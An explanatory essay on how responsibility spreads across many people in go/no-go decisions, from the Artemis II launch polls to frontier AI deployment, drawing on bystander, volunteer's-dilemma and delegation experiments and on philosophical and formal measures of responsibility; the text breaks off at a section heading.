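# Diffuse responsibility for go/no-go decisions on high-risk operations and AI deployments

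## What a go/no-go decision is and who takes part in it

A go/no-go decision determines, at a set point, whether an operation or release proceeds or waits. Launch teams make one before a rocket lifts off. Drilling crews and military commanders also make them, as do companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems when they decide whether to deploy a new model. Many people usually contribute to the decision, and if things go badly it can be hard to find out afterwards who made it.

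Rocket launches are the clearest example, because launch teams make the decision aloud. On 1 April 2026, NASA launched four astronauts on the Artemis II mission around the Moon. According to NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026), launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson polled her team at 6:22 p.m. on whether to begin the last ten minutes of the countdown. The team unanimously answered "go", and the rocket lifted off at 6:35.

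Artemis II had two go/no-go polls, and CNN's *Artemis II views, countdown & launch* carried both. First the NASA test director, who runs the countdown on the launch director's behalf, called some nine stations, including the test conductors, the safety console, the flight director in Houston and the crew's commander. When all had answered, he told the launch director that the team was ready. She then ran a shorter poll of the chief engineers, the chief safety officers, the weather officer, the chair of the mission management team (the managers who rule on risks to the flight) and the crew again. She told the test director that he had "a go to proceed with countdown" only after this second poll.

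Each station's "go" was a **sign-off**, a recorded statement by one reviewer that their part is ready. A weather officer's "go" does not cover the engines. The launch director's "go" was an **approval**, which NASA defines in its programme rules as authorisation by a required management official to proceed with a proposed course of action. For that step in the countdown, she was the **decision owner**, the identifiable person who makes the final choice and must answer for it.

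### What goes into a "go"

The people in the poll compare readings from the rocket, the ground equipment and the sky with rules the team wrote beforehand. Launch teams call these rules launch commit criteria, and Blackwell-Thompson calls them "your Go, No Go rules" in the podcast episode NASA's *Artemis II* (2025). Some are quite elaborate. Local 10's *NASA Artemis II* (2026) lists one under which the team must wait 30 minutes after lightning strikes within 10 nautical miles of the flight path, unless certain conditions on cloud distance and electrical fields hold. Writing the rules early lets the team argue about them before the countdown starts. No list covers everything, and NASA leaves the judgement on weather hazards outside the guidelines to the launch director.

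An incident before the polls shows how evidence, criteria and recommendation fit together. A console operator asked for a hold because the radio link to Orion, the crew's capsule, had weakened. A measure of signal quality that should have been between 10 and 13 had dropped to 2 before recovering. The operator called this a violation of a launch criterion but recommended "go" because the reading was back to normal. Others on the loop then asked how many samples had been bad. The equipment took one sample every ten seconds and the rule allowed up to three bad ones. The operator found only one, so there had been no violation. The operator repeated the **recommendation**, which is advice that does not bind the decision owner, and the launch director concurred.

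A faulty battery reading earlier that afternoon was harder to resolve. The launch abort system, a tower on top of the rocket that can pull the capsule clear in an emergency, has two batteries, and one of them showed a temperature far outside its usual range. Engineers reviewed the data from charging the batteries and concluded that the sensor was wrong and the battery was fine. Going ahead still meant changing a launch criterion, so the decision went to the mission management team, which accepted the risk. This was an **override**, a decision to proceed despite a recorded objection or failed criterion. An override can be sensible, as this one seems to have been, but a named person needs to be responsible for it because the rule written in advance no longer settles the decision.

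The managers accepted **residual risk**, the risk that remains after safeguards. Every "go" involves some. Wattles (2026), in *Unanimous vote in key risk assessment has moon mission crew barreling toward*, reported on the two-day readiness review that NASA held in March, three weeks before the flight. One worry was Orion's heat shield, because a similar shield had come back cracked and pitted from an uncrewed test in 2022. NASA changed the capsule's return path to reduce the danger. Some critics thought this was inadequate, but nobody inside NASA dissented. The managers accepted the remaining risk without publishing a figure for it, although before the 2022 flight NASA had estimated the chance of losing the capsule at 1 in 125. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said he was not sure what such numbers mean in reality, given how little flight history the rocket had.

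NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) requires a single person with the proper authority to answer for each decision to accept a risk, and a committee cannot take that person's place. The launch commentator said of the battery that the managers "all fully accepted it". That could be consistent with the requirement if the chair decided after hearing from the other managers, but an investigator couldn't tell from the statement who was accountable.

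A **veto** is the power of one person or body to hold the operation without winning a vote. At 5 p.m. the Eastern Range, which oversees safety along the flight path, was having trouble communicating with the system that destroys the rocket if it veers off course. Without assurance that this system would work, NASA wrote, the launch would be "no-go". Engineers found a way to test it and had cleared the problem by 5:15. Had they failed, "go" answers from all the other stations would not have been enough to launch.

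People who object but hold no veto need another way to challenge a decision. NASA gives team members three choices when they assess a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. The dissenter must put the objection on record, and it goes to managers at least two levels above the original decision. They may appeal as far as the head of the agency. The written record matters because a spoken objection can fail to reach senior managers, as the engineers' objections did before the fatal launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

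The last step is **reversal**, taking back a "go" already given. This became harder as the Artemis II countdown neared lift-off. The team could hold the clock at six minutes before lift-off for almost the whole launch window. Between six minutes and ninety seconds, they had three minutes to fix a problem before having to return to the ten-minute mark. After the rocket's own computers took over, about half a minute before lift-off, any stop would have ended the attempt for the day. The operator of the launch software had a button to pause the count. According to NASA's *Artemis Teams Successfully Test Uninterruptible Power for Mobile Launcher*, only the launch director and her assistant can flip the abort switch for emergencies on the pad.

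A **decision right** is the recognised power to take one step in a decision, such as recommending, approving, vetoing, overriding or reversing it. Different people can hold different decision rights. In the Artemis firing room, several people could stop the count, and one person could let it continue.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a launch fails because a valve stuck. Several people are responsible, each in a different sense. The technician was responsible for installing the valve. The launch director had authority over whether the rocket flew. The head of the programme must now explain the failure to an inquiry. A supervisor at the supplier, who knew that the valve had failed a test and hid the result, is responsible in the sense that he deserves blame.

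These four senses of responsibility (task, authority, accountability and blame) often apply to different people. The launch director in the example had the authority but may deserve no blame, because he decided reasonably on false evidence. The supervisor deserves a great deal of blame despite having no authority over the launch. It is also not rare for someone to have to account for a decision that she had no power to change. Much confusion after accidents comes from using "responsibility" for all four. For example, a manager may say "I take responsibility" to mean that she will answer questions, while her listeners hear an admission of fault.

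NASA's rule on accepting risk deliberately joins two of the senses of responsibility by requiring that the person who has to account for the decision also have the authority to make it. Blame is a separate question that nobody can settle in advance.

### Many hands and informal chains of command

At a news conference after the March review, Lori Glaze, a senior NASA official, said that thousands of people had worked to prepare the flight. With that many contributors, a failure may not be any one person's doing. Each person may have done a reasonable job on a small part, and the fault may lie where two parts meet, which neither sign-off covered. The difficulty of finding who is responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed is called the **problem of many hands**. It arises for all four senses of responsibility but is most severe for blame, because when a thousand people are each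 slightly at fault, it would not be fair to punish any of them for the whole failure.

**Diffusion of responsibility** is the tendency of each person to feel less bound to act when others could act too. It is easily confused with the problem of many hands, which investigators face when they look back at a decision. Diffusion affects participants while they can still change the decision, as when an engineer with a doubt keeps quiet, assuming someone at the safety console has noticed. The problem of many hands can worsen diffusion, since a person who expects that nobody will trace the outcome to them has less reason to speak.

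The **informal chain of command** consists of the people who in practice give or block permission, where they differ from those the organisation chart authorises to approve or veto. For example, a programme manager with no place in the launch poll might have such a well-known temper that no station will call "no-go" without checking with him first. He could then keep stations from holding the launch even though each has the formal power to do so, and the recording of the poll would contain no trace of him. An informal chain can also make an operation safer, as when everybody waits for the approval of one experienced engineer who has no formal say. Either way, someone who reads only the official record will identify the wrong decision owner.

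### When the decision concerns an AI model

An AI model of the kind discussed here consists mostly of billions or more numbers called weights. Its developer sets them by training, in which a computer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's performance. A **frontier model** is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Such a model has no single launch day and requires go/no-go decisions at several stages of its development and use.

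Before and during training, the developer decides whether to start a costly run, what data to use and whether to continue. These decisions matter even though nobody outside the developer can use the model yet, because the model gains its abilities during training and developers cannot fully predict what they will be.

Testing follows, though some of it happens during training. Staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, examine what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and how well its safeguards hold up. The decision at this stage is whether the evidence is good enough to rely on. That depends partly on access, since outsiders who see only the model's answers can miss dangers they might find by examining its inner workings.

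**Internal deployment** is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide to do this than about how they release products. Teams can also start using a model internally one after another, without anyone holding a go/no-go poll.

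Public release is the stage that most resembles a launch. The developer may later withdraw the model, by choice or because a government orders it. Keeping a model in service is also a decision, but no deadline forces anyone to make it.

Each of these stages has the same parts as the Artemis decision. Ziosi and colleagues describe the standard procedure as a loop in which the developer compares the estimated risk with criteria set earlier and proceeds if the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and assesses the risk again. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer halts the deployment or recalls the model. To justify a "go", some developers have begun to write a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Other industries have long used safety cases. Ziosi and colleagues question how well the method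 suits a technology that changes this fast, since a safety case cannot rule out dangers nobody has thought of, and a tidy argument may make people overconfident.

Two parts fit AI deployment less well: the source of the criteria and the veto. In US aviation a regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI companies largely write their own thresholds and approval rules, and apply them in different ways. In a launch poll, one "no-go" is enough to stop the launch. Ziosi and colleagues report that it remains unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make an AI model as a whole unacceptable, or how to weigh a risk of cyberattacks against, say, one of discrimination. Some industries allow more risk in one place if risk falls by at least as much elsewhere. A developer that reasons this way replaces the veto with an overall estimate of risk, which gives whoever makes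 the estimate a good deal of power.

### How far a release can be undone

Once a rocket's solid boosters light, nobody can call the launch back, though the crew may still escape. An AI developer can release a model in stages. It might admit a few dozen testers, then paying customers, then everyone, and watch for trouble at each step. Each expansion is a small go/no-go decision. Staging limits the harm from mistakes, but it also spreads the choice over weeks and many people, which makes it harder to say afterwards who decided on the release, or when.

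A release is also partly reversible as long as the developer keeps the weights private. In hosted access, the model runs on computers the company controls and users reach it over the internet, so the company can tighten the safeguards, close an account, return to an older version or switch the model off. It cannot take back advice the model has already given, and a program that a criminal wrote with its help still works. Reversal also disrupts customers more over time, because they build their own products on the model.

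This changes when the weights become public, because anyone can then copy them and run the model on their own machines, and deleting the original download doesn't remove those copies. Safeguards inside the model then offer limited protection. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for removing dangerous abilities from a model mostly suppress them, and that a determined user can bring them back, for example by training the model a little further. Theft of the weights has the same effect, but without anyone having approved the release. Whoever approves the publication of a model's weights therefore accepts the residual risk of every later use, including uses by people who have removed the safeguards, and the developer cannot reverse that decision later.

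## Why shared decisions go unchallenged

An engineer who doubts that an operation is safe may keep quiet for many reasons, such as a bad-tempered manager or thin data. Some of these reasons get stronger as more people share the decision. Psychologists and economists have studied these since the 1960s, mostly in experiments with students and fairly small stakes, so applying the results to launch teams and release committees takes some judgement.

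### Waiting for someone else to act

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York, and newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched without helping. Researchers have since questioned that account, but it led Darley and Latané to test whether people are slower to help when they think others are present (*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, 1968).

In one experiment, 72 students, mostly women, joined what they thought was a group discussion of the problems of college life over an intercom. Each student sat alone in a small room, and the other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures, and on their second turn began to stammer and choke and asked for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the student could not find out what the others were doing. The experimenter had promised not to listen, so the student had to leave the room to get help.

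The experimenters varied how many other people each student believed were listening. Of the students who thought they alone had heard the seizure, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, about two minutes in. That fell to 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Everyone in the first group eventually went for help, but 38% of the last group never did.

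Darley and Latané suggested that a crowd might have this effect because neither the duty to help nor the blame for failing to help falls on anyone in particular. They also suggested that each person can assume somebody else has already acted and that a second report would only add confusion.

The students who stayed in their rooms were concerned about the man. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether he was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding whether to help when the experiment ended. In any review where silence counts as agreement, a reviewer who is similarly undecided at the deadline looks the same as one who is satisfied. A launch poll avoids this problem by requiring each station to answer aloud.

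The students were also poor judges of what had influenced them. Those in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that this had not affected their behaviour. If reviewers are no better at this, asking them afterwards whether the panel's size affected them won't reveal much. Personality tests did not predict who would help, which suggests that an organisation cannot solve the problem just by choosing conscientious people.

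### One person's silence and the group's

For safety, the question is usually whether anyone at all speaks up, and a larger group has more people who might. Darley and Latané saw this and gave a formula for it. If each of *n* people acts with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*

"Bystander Intervention in Emergencies" puts the chance that at least one listener would go for help at 85% with one listener, 86% with two and 84% with five. The drop in each person's willingness to help almost exactly cancelled the increase in the number of people. But help came later with more listeners. By 45 seconds, a lone listener had about a 50% chance of having gone for help, while the calculated chance that anyone in a group of five had done so was zero. A delay of a minute or two is harmless in a review that lasts a month, but it could be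 serious late in a countdown.

Later work has confirmed the effect on individuals, with some limits. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a modest effect and much smaller than the seizure experiment alone would suggest. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

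In an earlier experiment led by Peter Fischer, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman in a staged scene. According to the British Psychological Society, when the man was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, against 6% of those who sat with another person. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. A plausible explanation is that obvious danger leaves less room to assume that all is well. If so, this is a problem for reviews, because the doubts that come up in them often concern less obvious dangers, such as a temperature reading slightly outside its usual range, which looks like an emergency only in hindsight.

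The most encouraging evidence comes from real fights. *Would I be Helped?*, by Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, examined 219 street-camera recordings of public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of them at least one bystander stepped in, for example by calming an aggressor or pulling him away. On average about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so most did nothing even though the victim usually got help. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.1.

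This doesn't contradict the seizure experiment. Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person was less likely to help in company, and camera footage can't show what the same bystander would have done alone. Their result is about the group as a whole, and it is strong evidence against the idea that crowds stand by. It probably applies best to decisions where everyone can see both the danger and one another. A reviewer who reads a document alone and ticks a box is more like the students on the intercom.

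### The volunteer's dilemma

The same problem arises even if everyone is rational and wants the operation to be safe. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) described a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit the whole group, but each member is better off if someone else volunteers. He linked it to the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané had described.

Suppose *N* people have noticed the same fault before a launch. If at least one objects, the team fixes the fault and each person gains a benefit *b*. Whoever objects suffers a loss *c*, which might be an awkward meeting or a reputation for causing delays. The loss is smaller than the benefit, so a person who was alone would certainly object. With several people present, each would prefer that someone else object. Each person does best to stay quiet if a colleague will object and to speak up otherwise, so no choice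 is best regardless of what the others do.

If the people are all alike and cannot coordinate, the natural solution is one in which each stays silent with the same probability, *q*. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their own behaviour while the others keep to theirs. For it to hold, objecting and staying silent must be equally good. A person who objects gets *b* − *c* for certain. A person who stays silent gets *b* unless all the other *N* − 1 people are silent too, which happens with probability *q*^(*N*−1). Setting the two equal gives

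*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1))

and so *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, or *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)). The fault goes unreported only if all *N* people are silent, which has probability *q*^*N*:

chance that nobody objects = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1))

The table shows the result when objecting costs a fifth of what it gains each person, and when it costs a tenth.

| People who know of the fault | Chance that each objects (*c*/*b* = 0.2) | Chance that nobody objects (*c*/*b* = 0.2) | Chance that nobody objects (*c*/*b* = 0.1) |
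| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 6% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% | 10% |

Adding people makes silence more likely, although the chance never rises above *c*/*b*. Most of the increase comes as the group grows from one person to about five. Reducing the burden of objecting helps more than shrinking the group. With ten people, halving the burden lowers the chance of silence from 17% to 8%, while halving the group lowers it only to 13%.

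The equilibrium also leaves each person no better off than if they objected every time. Objecting and staying silent have the same expected payoff, *b* − *c*, so in this model no one gains from having colleagues who might speak up.

*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the game in a laboratory with groups of different sizes. People in larger groups volunteered less often, as the formula predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up without a volunteer, which is the opposite of what the formula predicts. One possible reason is that people don't calculate as precisely as the formula assumes. If each of 50 people has even a 5% chance of objecting on impulse or principle, the chance that all 50 stay silent is about 8%, well below the roughly 20% that the formula gives when *c*/*b* is 0.2. The street-camera results point the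 same way. The prediction about individuals therefore has better support than the claim that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer.

The game has other equilibria, in which one person always volunteers and the rest never do. These are much better, because the fault is always reported and only one person bears the burden of reporting it. Diekmann (1993) noted that groups usually cannot reach them without coordination, since nothing in the game determines who should volunteer. An organisation can decide this by giving one named person the job of raising a particular kind of fault. This is a reason to assign the job before the operation, even if everyone on the team is competent to do it.

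The model assumes that everyone knows of the fault, which is often untrue. People may stay silent even if each only believes that others know. The model can also apply to the effort of looking for faults. A reviewer who expects four colleagues to read a 300-page report carefully has less reason to do so herself, and may never form any doubts to raise.

### Whether one objection would change anything

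A single objection is always enough in the volunteer's dilemma, but in many organisations a majority can outvote the objector or a manager can find someone else to sign. People can then also excuse going along by saying the result would have been the same anyway. Economists call a person pivotal when their own choice decides the outcome.

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested the excuse in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* by offering students ten euros in return for the death of a healthy mouse. The mice were surplus animals from laboratories, which would otherwise have killed them, but the students learned this only afterwards. Of the 124 students who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. Another 128 decided in groups of eight, without knowing the others' choices, and if at least one member took the money, all eight mice died. In this condition 58.6% took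 the money, including at least one person in every group, so all of the groups' mice died.

Among the students in groups, those who thought their choice was unlikely to matter took the money more often, even though eight mice would die. In the experiment's model, *p* is the chance, as a student sees it, that all the others will refuse, so refusing saves the mice only with probability *p*. A student who cares only about consequences will refuse if the deaths trouble him more than 1/*p* times as much as the ten euros please him. At *p* = 1 the deaths only have to trouble him more than the money pleases him, but at *p* = 0.1 they have to trouble him more than ten times as much.

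The experimenters repeated the test with a donation to a charity for children with cancer in place of the mice. Of the students deciding alone, 39.7% kept ten euros for themselves instead of giving fifteen to the charity. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation, 58.3% kept the money, and every group lost its donation. When the students unexpectedly had to choose again, those deciding alone behaved much as before. In the groups, where students had learned how little their own restraint achieved, selfish choices rose by another 12.5 percentage points.

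People may act on a belief that their choice doesn't matter, or they may adopt that belief afterwards to excuse themselves. To check, Falk and colleagues asked 87 people who had not taken part in the charity experiment to estimate the chance that all seven others in a participant's group would refuse the money. Their estimates were close to the participants' own, which makes self-deception less likely as the main explanation. If anything, the participants overestimated their influence, since the actual chance was about 0.2%.

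In another version, the eight students chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Only about a third took the money while the donation was still intact and refusing might make a difference, but once somebody had taken it, about 95% of those who followed did too. In both the mouse and charity experiments, about 18% of students who were certain that refusing would change nothing still refused.

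In these experiments one bad choice was enough to cause the harm, whereas in a launch poll one "no-go" is enough to prevent it. The voting rule can greatly affect how much an objector achieves. Suppose that seven reviewers decide by majority and that six of them each have an independent 20% chance of voting "no". The seventh reviewer's "no" decides the outcome only if the other six split evenly, which happens about 8% of the time. If each reviewer has a veto, her "no" decides the outcome whenever the other six all vote "go", which happens about 26% of the time. Otherwise another reviewer's veto stops the operation anyway, so it never goes ahead over her objection.

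A veto largely removes the excuse that an objection is useless, but each reviewer can still hope that another will object instead. A veto is also worth less if the organisation can replace the person who holds it. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide losses at the energy company Enron, later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO". He added that this did not excuse what he had done. A safety reviewer who expects to be replaced for using a veto will probably see little point in using it.

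### Handing the decision to someone else

People with authority can also reduce their sense of responsibility by delegating the decision. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. The usual explanation is that people who hire an agent feel less responsible for the result, while agents feel they are only carrying out someone else's wishes.

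Outsiders also seem to accept the transfer of responsibility, according to *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012). In each group of four, the first player could split 20 points equally, or give nine each to himself and the second player and one each to the other two. He could also pass the choice to the second player, who had the same interest in the unequal split. In some versions, one of the two players disadvantaged by the unequal split could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

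When the first player chose the unequal split, he lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. When he passed the choice on and the second player chose the unequal split, the first player lost only 1.31 points on average and the second lost 3.96. Most of the punishment went to the second player, who made the final choice, even though the first player had known what might happen and could have prevented it by choosing the equal split himself.

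The threat of punishment raised the share of first players who delegated the choice from 17% to 56%. Under that threat, delegating earned them an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the equal split and 4.73 for choosing the unequal one. When other participants played the game ten times, the punishers did not learn to see through this tactic, but more first players learned to use it. The share of choices delegated rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

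In another version, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die, which picked the unequal split 40% of the time. When it did, he lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 in that version when he chose the unequal split himself. Leaving the choice to the die reduced his loss, but by less than leaving it to another person had.

Bartling and Fischbacher also describe a consulting firm that advertised temporary executives who would make the unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent management could start with a clean reputation. The experiment deliberately excluded good reasons to delegate, such as the delegate's better knowledge, and it shows that delegation can benefit the original decision-maker even when the delegate knows nothing more. A manager who refers a risky override to a committee may want its expertise, its protection or both, and an observer usually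 can't tell which.

### What another sign-off adds

Organisations often respond to an accident by adding reviewers. Whether this helps depends first on whether the new reviewers check the same things as the old ones. An extra station in a launch poll covers another part of the operation, so it gives no second opinion on the existing parts. If nine stations each had a 1% chance of missing a serious fault in their own area, then even if all nine said "go", the chance that at least one such fault got through would be about 9%.

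Reviewers who examine the same thing provide redundancy, because one can catch what another misses. Suppose that each of three reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, the three together would let through 8 faults in a thousand (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 200 for a single reviewer.

Reviewers' errors are often not independent. The reviewers may have read the same test report, trained at the same company or used the same software to look for faults. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of faults, and 30% of each reviewer's misses come from a cause that affects all of them at once, such as an error in the shared report. Because of that cause alone, all three miss the same 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of faults. Each reviewer also misses about 15% of the remaining 94%, and all three miss the same one of these faults about 0.3% of the time. In total, about 6.3% of faults get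 past all three reviewers, nearly eight times the 0.8% that would if their errors were independent.

| Reviewers | Faults that all miss, if independent | Faults that all miss, if 30% of each reviewer's misses share a cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.0% |

The second reviewer is worth having in either case. After the third, extra reviewers who rely on the same report add almost nothing, and no number of them will bring the share of faults missed below 6%. Commissioning a second test would be much better. If that cut the shared part from 30% of each reviewer's misses to 10%, three reviewers together would miss about 2.6% of faults. These figures are invented, and in a real review nobody knows the shared fraction exactly. Still, a dozen signatures on a document are weak evidence if all the signatories relied on the same page.

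### When more checks make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can reduce safety, a possibility the arithmetic so far leaves out. He was writing about security at nuclear facilities, where the obvious response to a threat is to hire more guards. He gave three ways this can backfire. An added component can cause a failure that brings down the whole system, as when a new guard turns out to be working for thieves. Guards who know there are others may slacken, which is another case of diffusion of responsibility. Managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

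If each guard had a one in a thousand chance of being an accomplice, a force of a hundred would have almost a 10% chance of containing at least one. Similarly, each additional reviewer needs access to the plans and could leak them or introduce a mistake.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, which allows a field test of whether checkers slacken. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2021) had observers follow nurses in a children's hospital as they gave about 5,000 doses. The rules required a double check for some 3,500 of these, but the second nurse worked independently in only about 1% of those cases. The first nurse nearly always shared information that could influence the second, so the two were likely to make the same mistake. The researchers found no significant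 link between required double checks and fewer errors. When the check was optional, errors were less common if nurses chose to make one, although those nurses may already have been more careful.

One objection to Sagan is that people would have to slacken severely before a group did worse than one person. Three independent reviewers together miss more faults than a single reviewer who misses 20% only if each of the three misses more than 58%. If 30% of their misses share a cause, the threshold falls to about 49%, which is still far worse than 20%. Studies of street-camera footage and laboratory experiments on the volunteer's dilemma also suggest that larger groups usually make up in numbers for what each member loses in effort.

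Greater risk-taking is harder to dismiss. Going from one reviewer to three, with 30% of misses shared, cuts the proportion of faults missed from 20% to 6.3%, a reduction of roughly two-thirds. The operation would still end up less safe if the people submitting work became so confident in the review that they let through more than about three times as many of their own faults. Such an increase may be unlikely for a team that has to sign for its own work, but it is easier to imagine when a deadline is close and everyone upstream has come to rely on the review to catch mistakes.

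## How responsibility is divided after something goes wrong

Suppose all five members of a panel say "go" to a rocket launch. A seal leaks in the cold, and the rocket explodes. Investigators find that the panel's seal engineer had seen a similar seal leak in a low-temperature test. The safety officer had received the test report but never opened it. The chair, the weather officer and the flight surgeon had not heard of the test. Who was responsible?

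Philosophers, computer scientists and lawyers divide responsibility in quite different ways. Some of their methods depend on whether three "go" votes were enough to launch or a single "no-go" would have stopped the launch.

### Blaming the top, everyone, or each person separately

The political scientist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named the problem of many hands and rejected the two usual responses to it, which are to blame whoever is at the top, in this case the chair, or to blame all five equally or the panel as a body. Blaming the chair may punish someone who could not have known about the seal. It may also punish nobody, since leaders can "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences, as Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility*. Blaming everyone equally treats the engineer who knew about the leak like the flight surgeon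 who didn't, which is unfair and gives the engineer little reason to speak up next time.

Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, holding them responsible for an outcome if they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. When five people all say "go" under majority rule, each can reply that the other four would have launched anyway. Thompson answered that if this excuse works for one member, it works for all of them, and nobody is responsible. He therefore counted an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act.

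Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so it doesn't excuse the safety officer. It may not excuse the chair either. Thompson held executives responsible if they knew that mistakes of that kind were probable, even if they didn't foresee the particular one. Such mistakes are probable when people have strong incentives to finish quickly. Thompson was sceptical of officials who say they had no choice. Usually they mean that they disliked their options, like Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The engineer may have feared for her job, but she could still have put an objection on record.

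This puts most of the responsibility on the engineer, somewhat less on the safety officer, perhaps some on the chair and little or none on the other two. I think most people would find that about right, but it leaves a problem that Thompson acknowledged. Failing to open a report is a small lapse, and all five people's lapses together may still seem much too small for the harm.

Thompson proposed holding people responsible for the design of the organisation as well. An investigator would ask why the safety officer could say "go" without confirming that he had read the report, and who could have changed that rule. Since many people may have shaped the rule over the years, Thompson wanted organisations to appoint overseers to find and correct such defects, and to blame them if they don't. He admitted that this adds more people who share responsibility, though their duties are more precisely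 defined. Overseers also need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best often have friends inside it.

### Measuring how much each vote mattered

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a number for one part of the problem. Their **degree of responsibility** is

1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that must change before this person's vote decides the outcome. A person who did nothing to cause the outcome has degree 0. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each of the six winning voters has degree 1.

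Under majority rule, two of the other four launch panel members must switch to "no-go" before the vote stands at 3–2 and each remaining "go" vote becomes decisive, so each member's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If one "no-go" is enough to hold the launch, no other vote needs to change, and each member's degree is 1.

| "Go" votes out of five | Degree of each "go" voter under majority rule | Degree of each "go" voter if one "no-go" holds the launch |
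| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | No launch |
| 3 | 1 | No launch |

The degrees add up to 5/3 under majority rule and to 5 if each member has a veto, so they are not shares of a fixed total. Under majority rule, a lone objector has degree 0 and raises the degree of each of the other four from 1/3 to 1/2, because their votes are then closer to decisive.

The formula can also allow for unequal voting power. Chockler and Halpern suggested dividing the weight of a person's vote by that weight plus the smallest total weight of other votes that must change to make that person's vote decisive. Suppose the chair has three votes, the four other members have one each, and a launch needs four votes. If all vote "go", one ordinary member must switch before the chair's vote becomes decisive, so the chair's degree of responsibility is 3/(3 + 1), or 3/4. For an ordinary member, votes with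 a total weight of three must change first, so that member's degree is 1/(1 + 3), or 1/4.

The degree of responsibility also depends on how one describes the situation. If the other members would have copied whatever the chair said, the chair's "no-go" would have stopped the launch even under majority rule, so the chair has degree 1 and the others have less. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence as a strength because it makes people argue about which description of events is correct. For a panel with an informal chain of command, that is the right argument to have, although the official record may do little to settle it.

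Chockler and Halpern separately defined **degree of blame** as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew before acting. In their example, one member of a ten-person firing squad has live bullets, and none of the ten knows who it is. That person has degree of responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

Suppose the seal engineer thought there was a 30% chance of a fatal leak and was sure the others would say "go". If each member had a veto, her degree of blame is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. Under majority rule it is 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. For a weather officer who put the chance of a leak at 1%, the figures are 0.01 and about 0.003, respectively. The safety officer may have been just as unworried, but a prosecutor would use the 30% he would have believed if he had read the report. Chockler and Halpern allow both calculations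 and leave courts to decide which one matters.

They acknowledged that neither number takes account of a person's intentions or the available alternatives, both of which a moral judgement needs. If holding the launch would have stranded a crew in orbit, the five votes would have the same degrees but deserve a different judgement. Chockler and Halpern also acknowledged that the measure does not distinguish a voter in a 1–0 majority from one in a 100–99 majority, since both have degree 1, and that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it.

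Under one standard principle of American tort law, which governs compensation for harm, a wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because someone else also caused the injury, and the victim can sometimes recover the full amount from whoever is able to pay. This is a serious objection to using the formula's 1/3 as a share of the compensation owed. The number can still be useful for comparing people because, as Thompson (2004) noted in *The Problem of Many Hands*, one official can be more responsible than another without owing a proportionate share of compensation.

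### When nobody seems to be responsible

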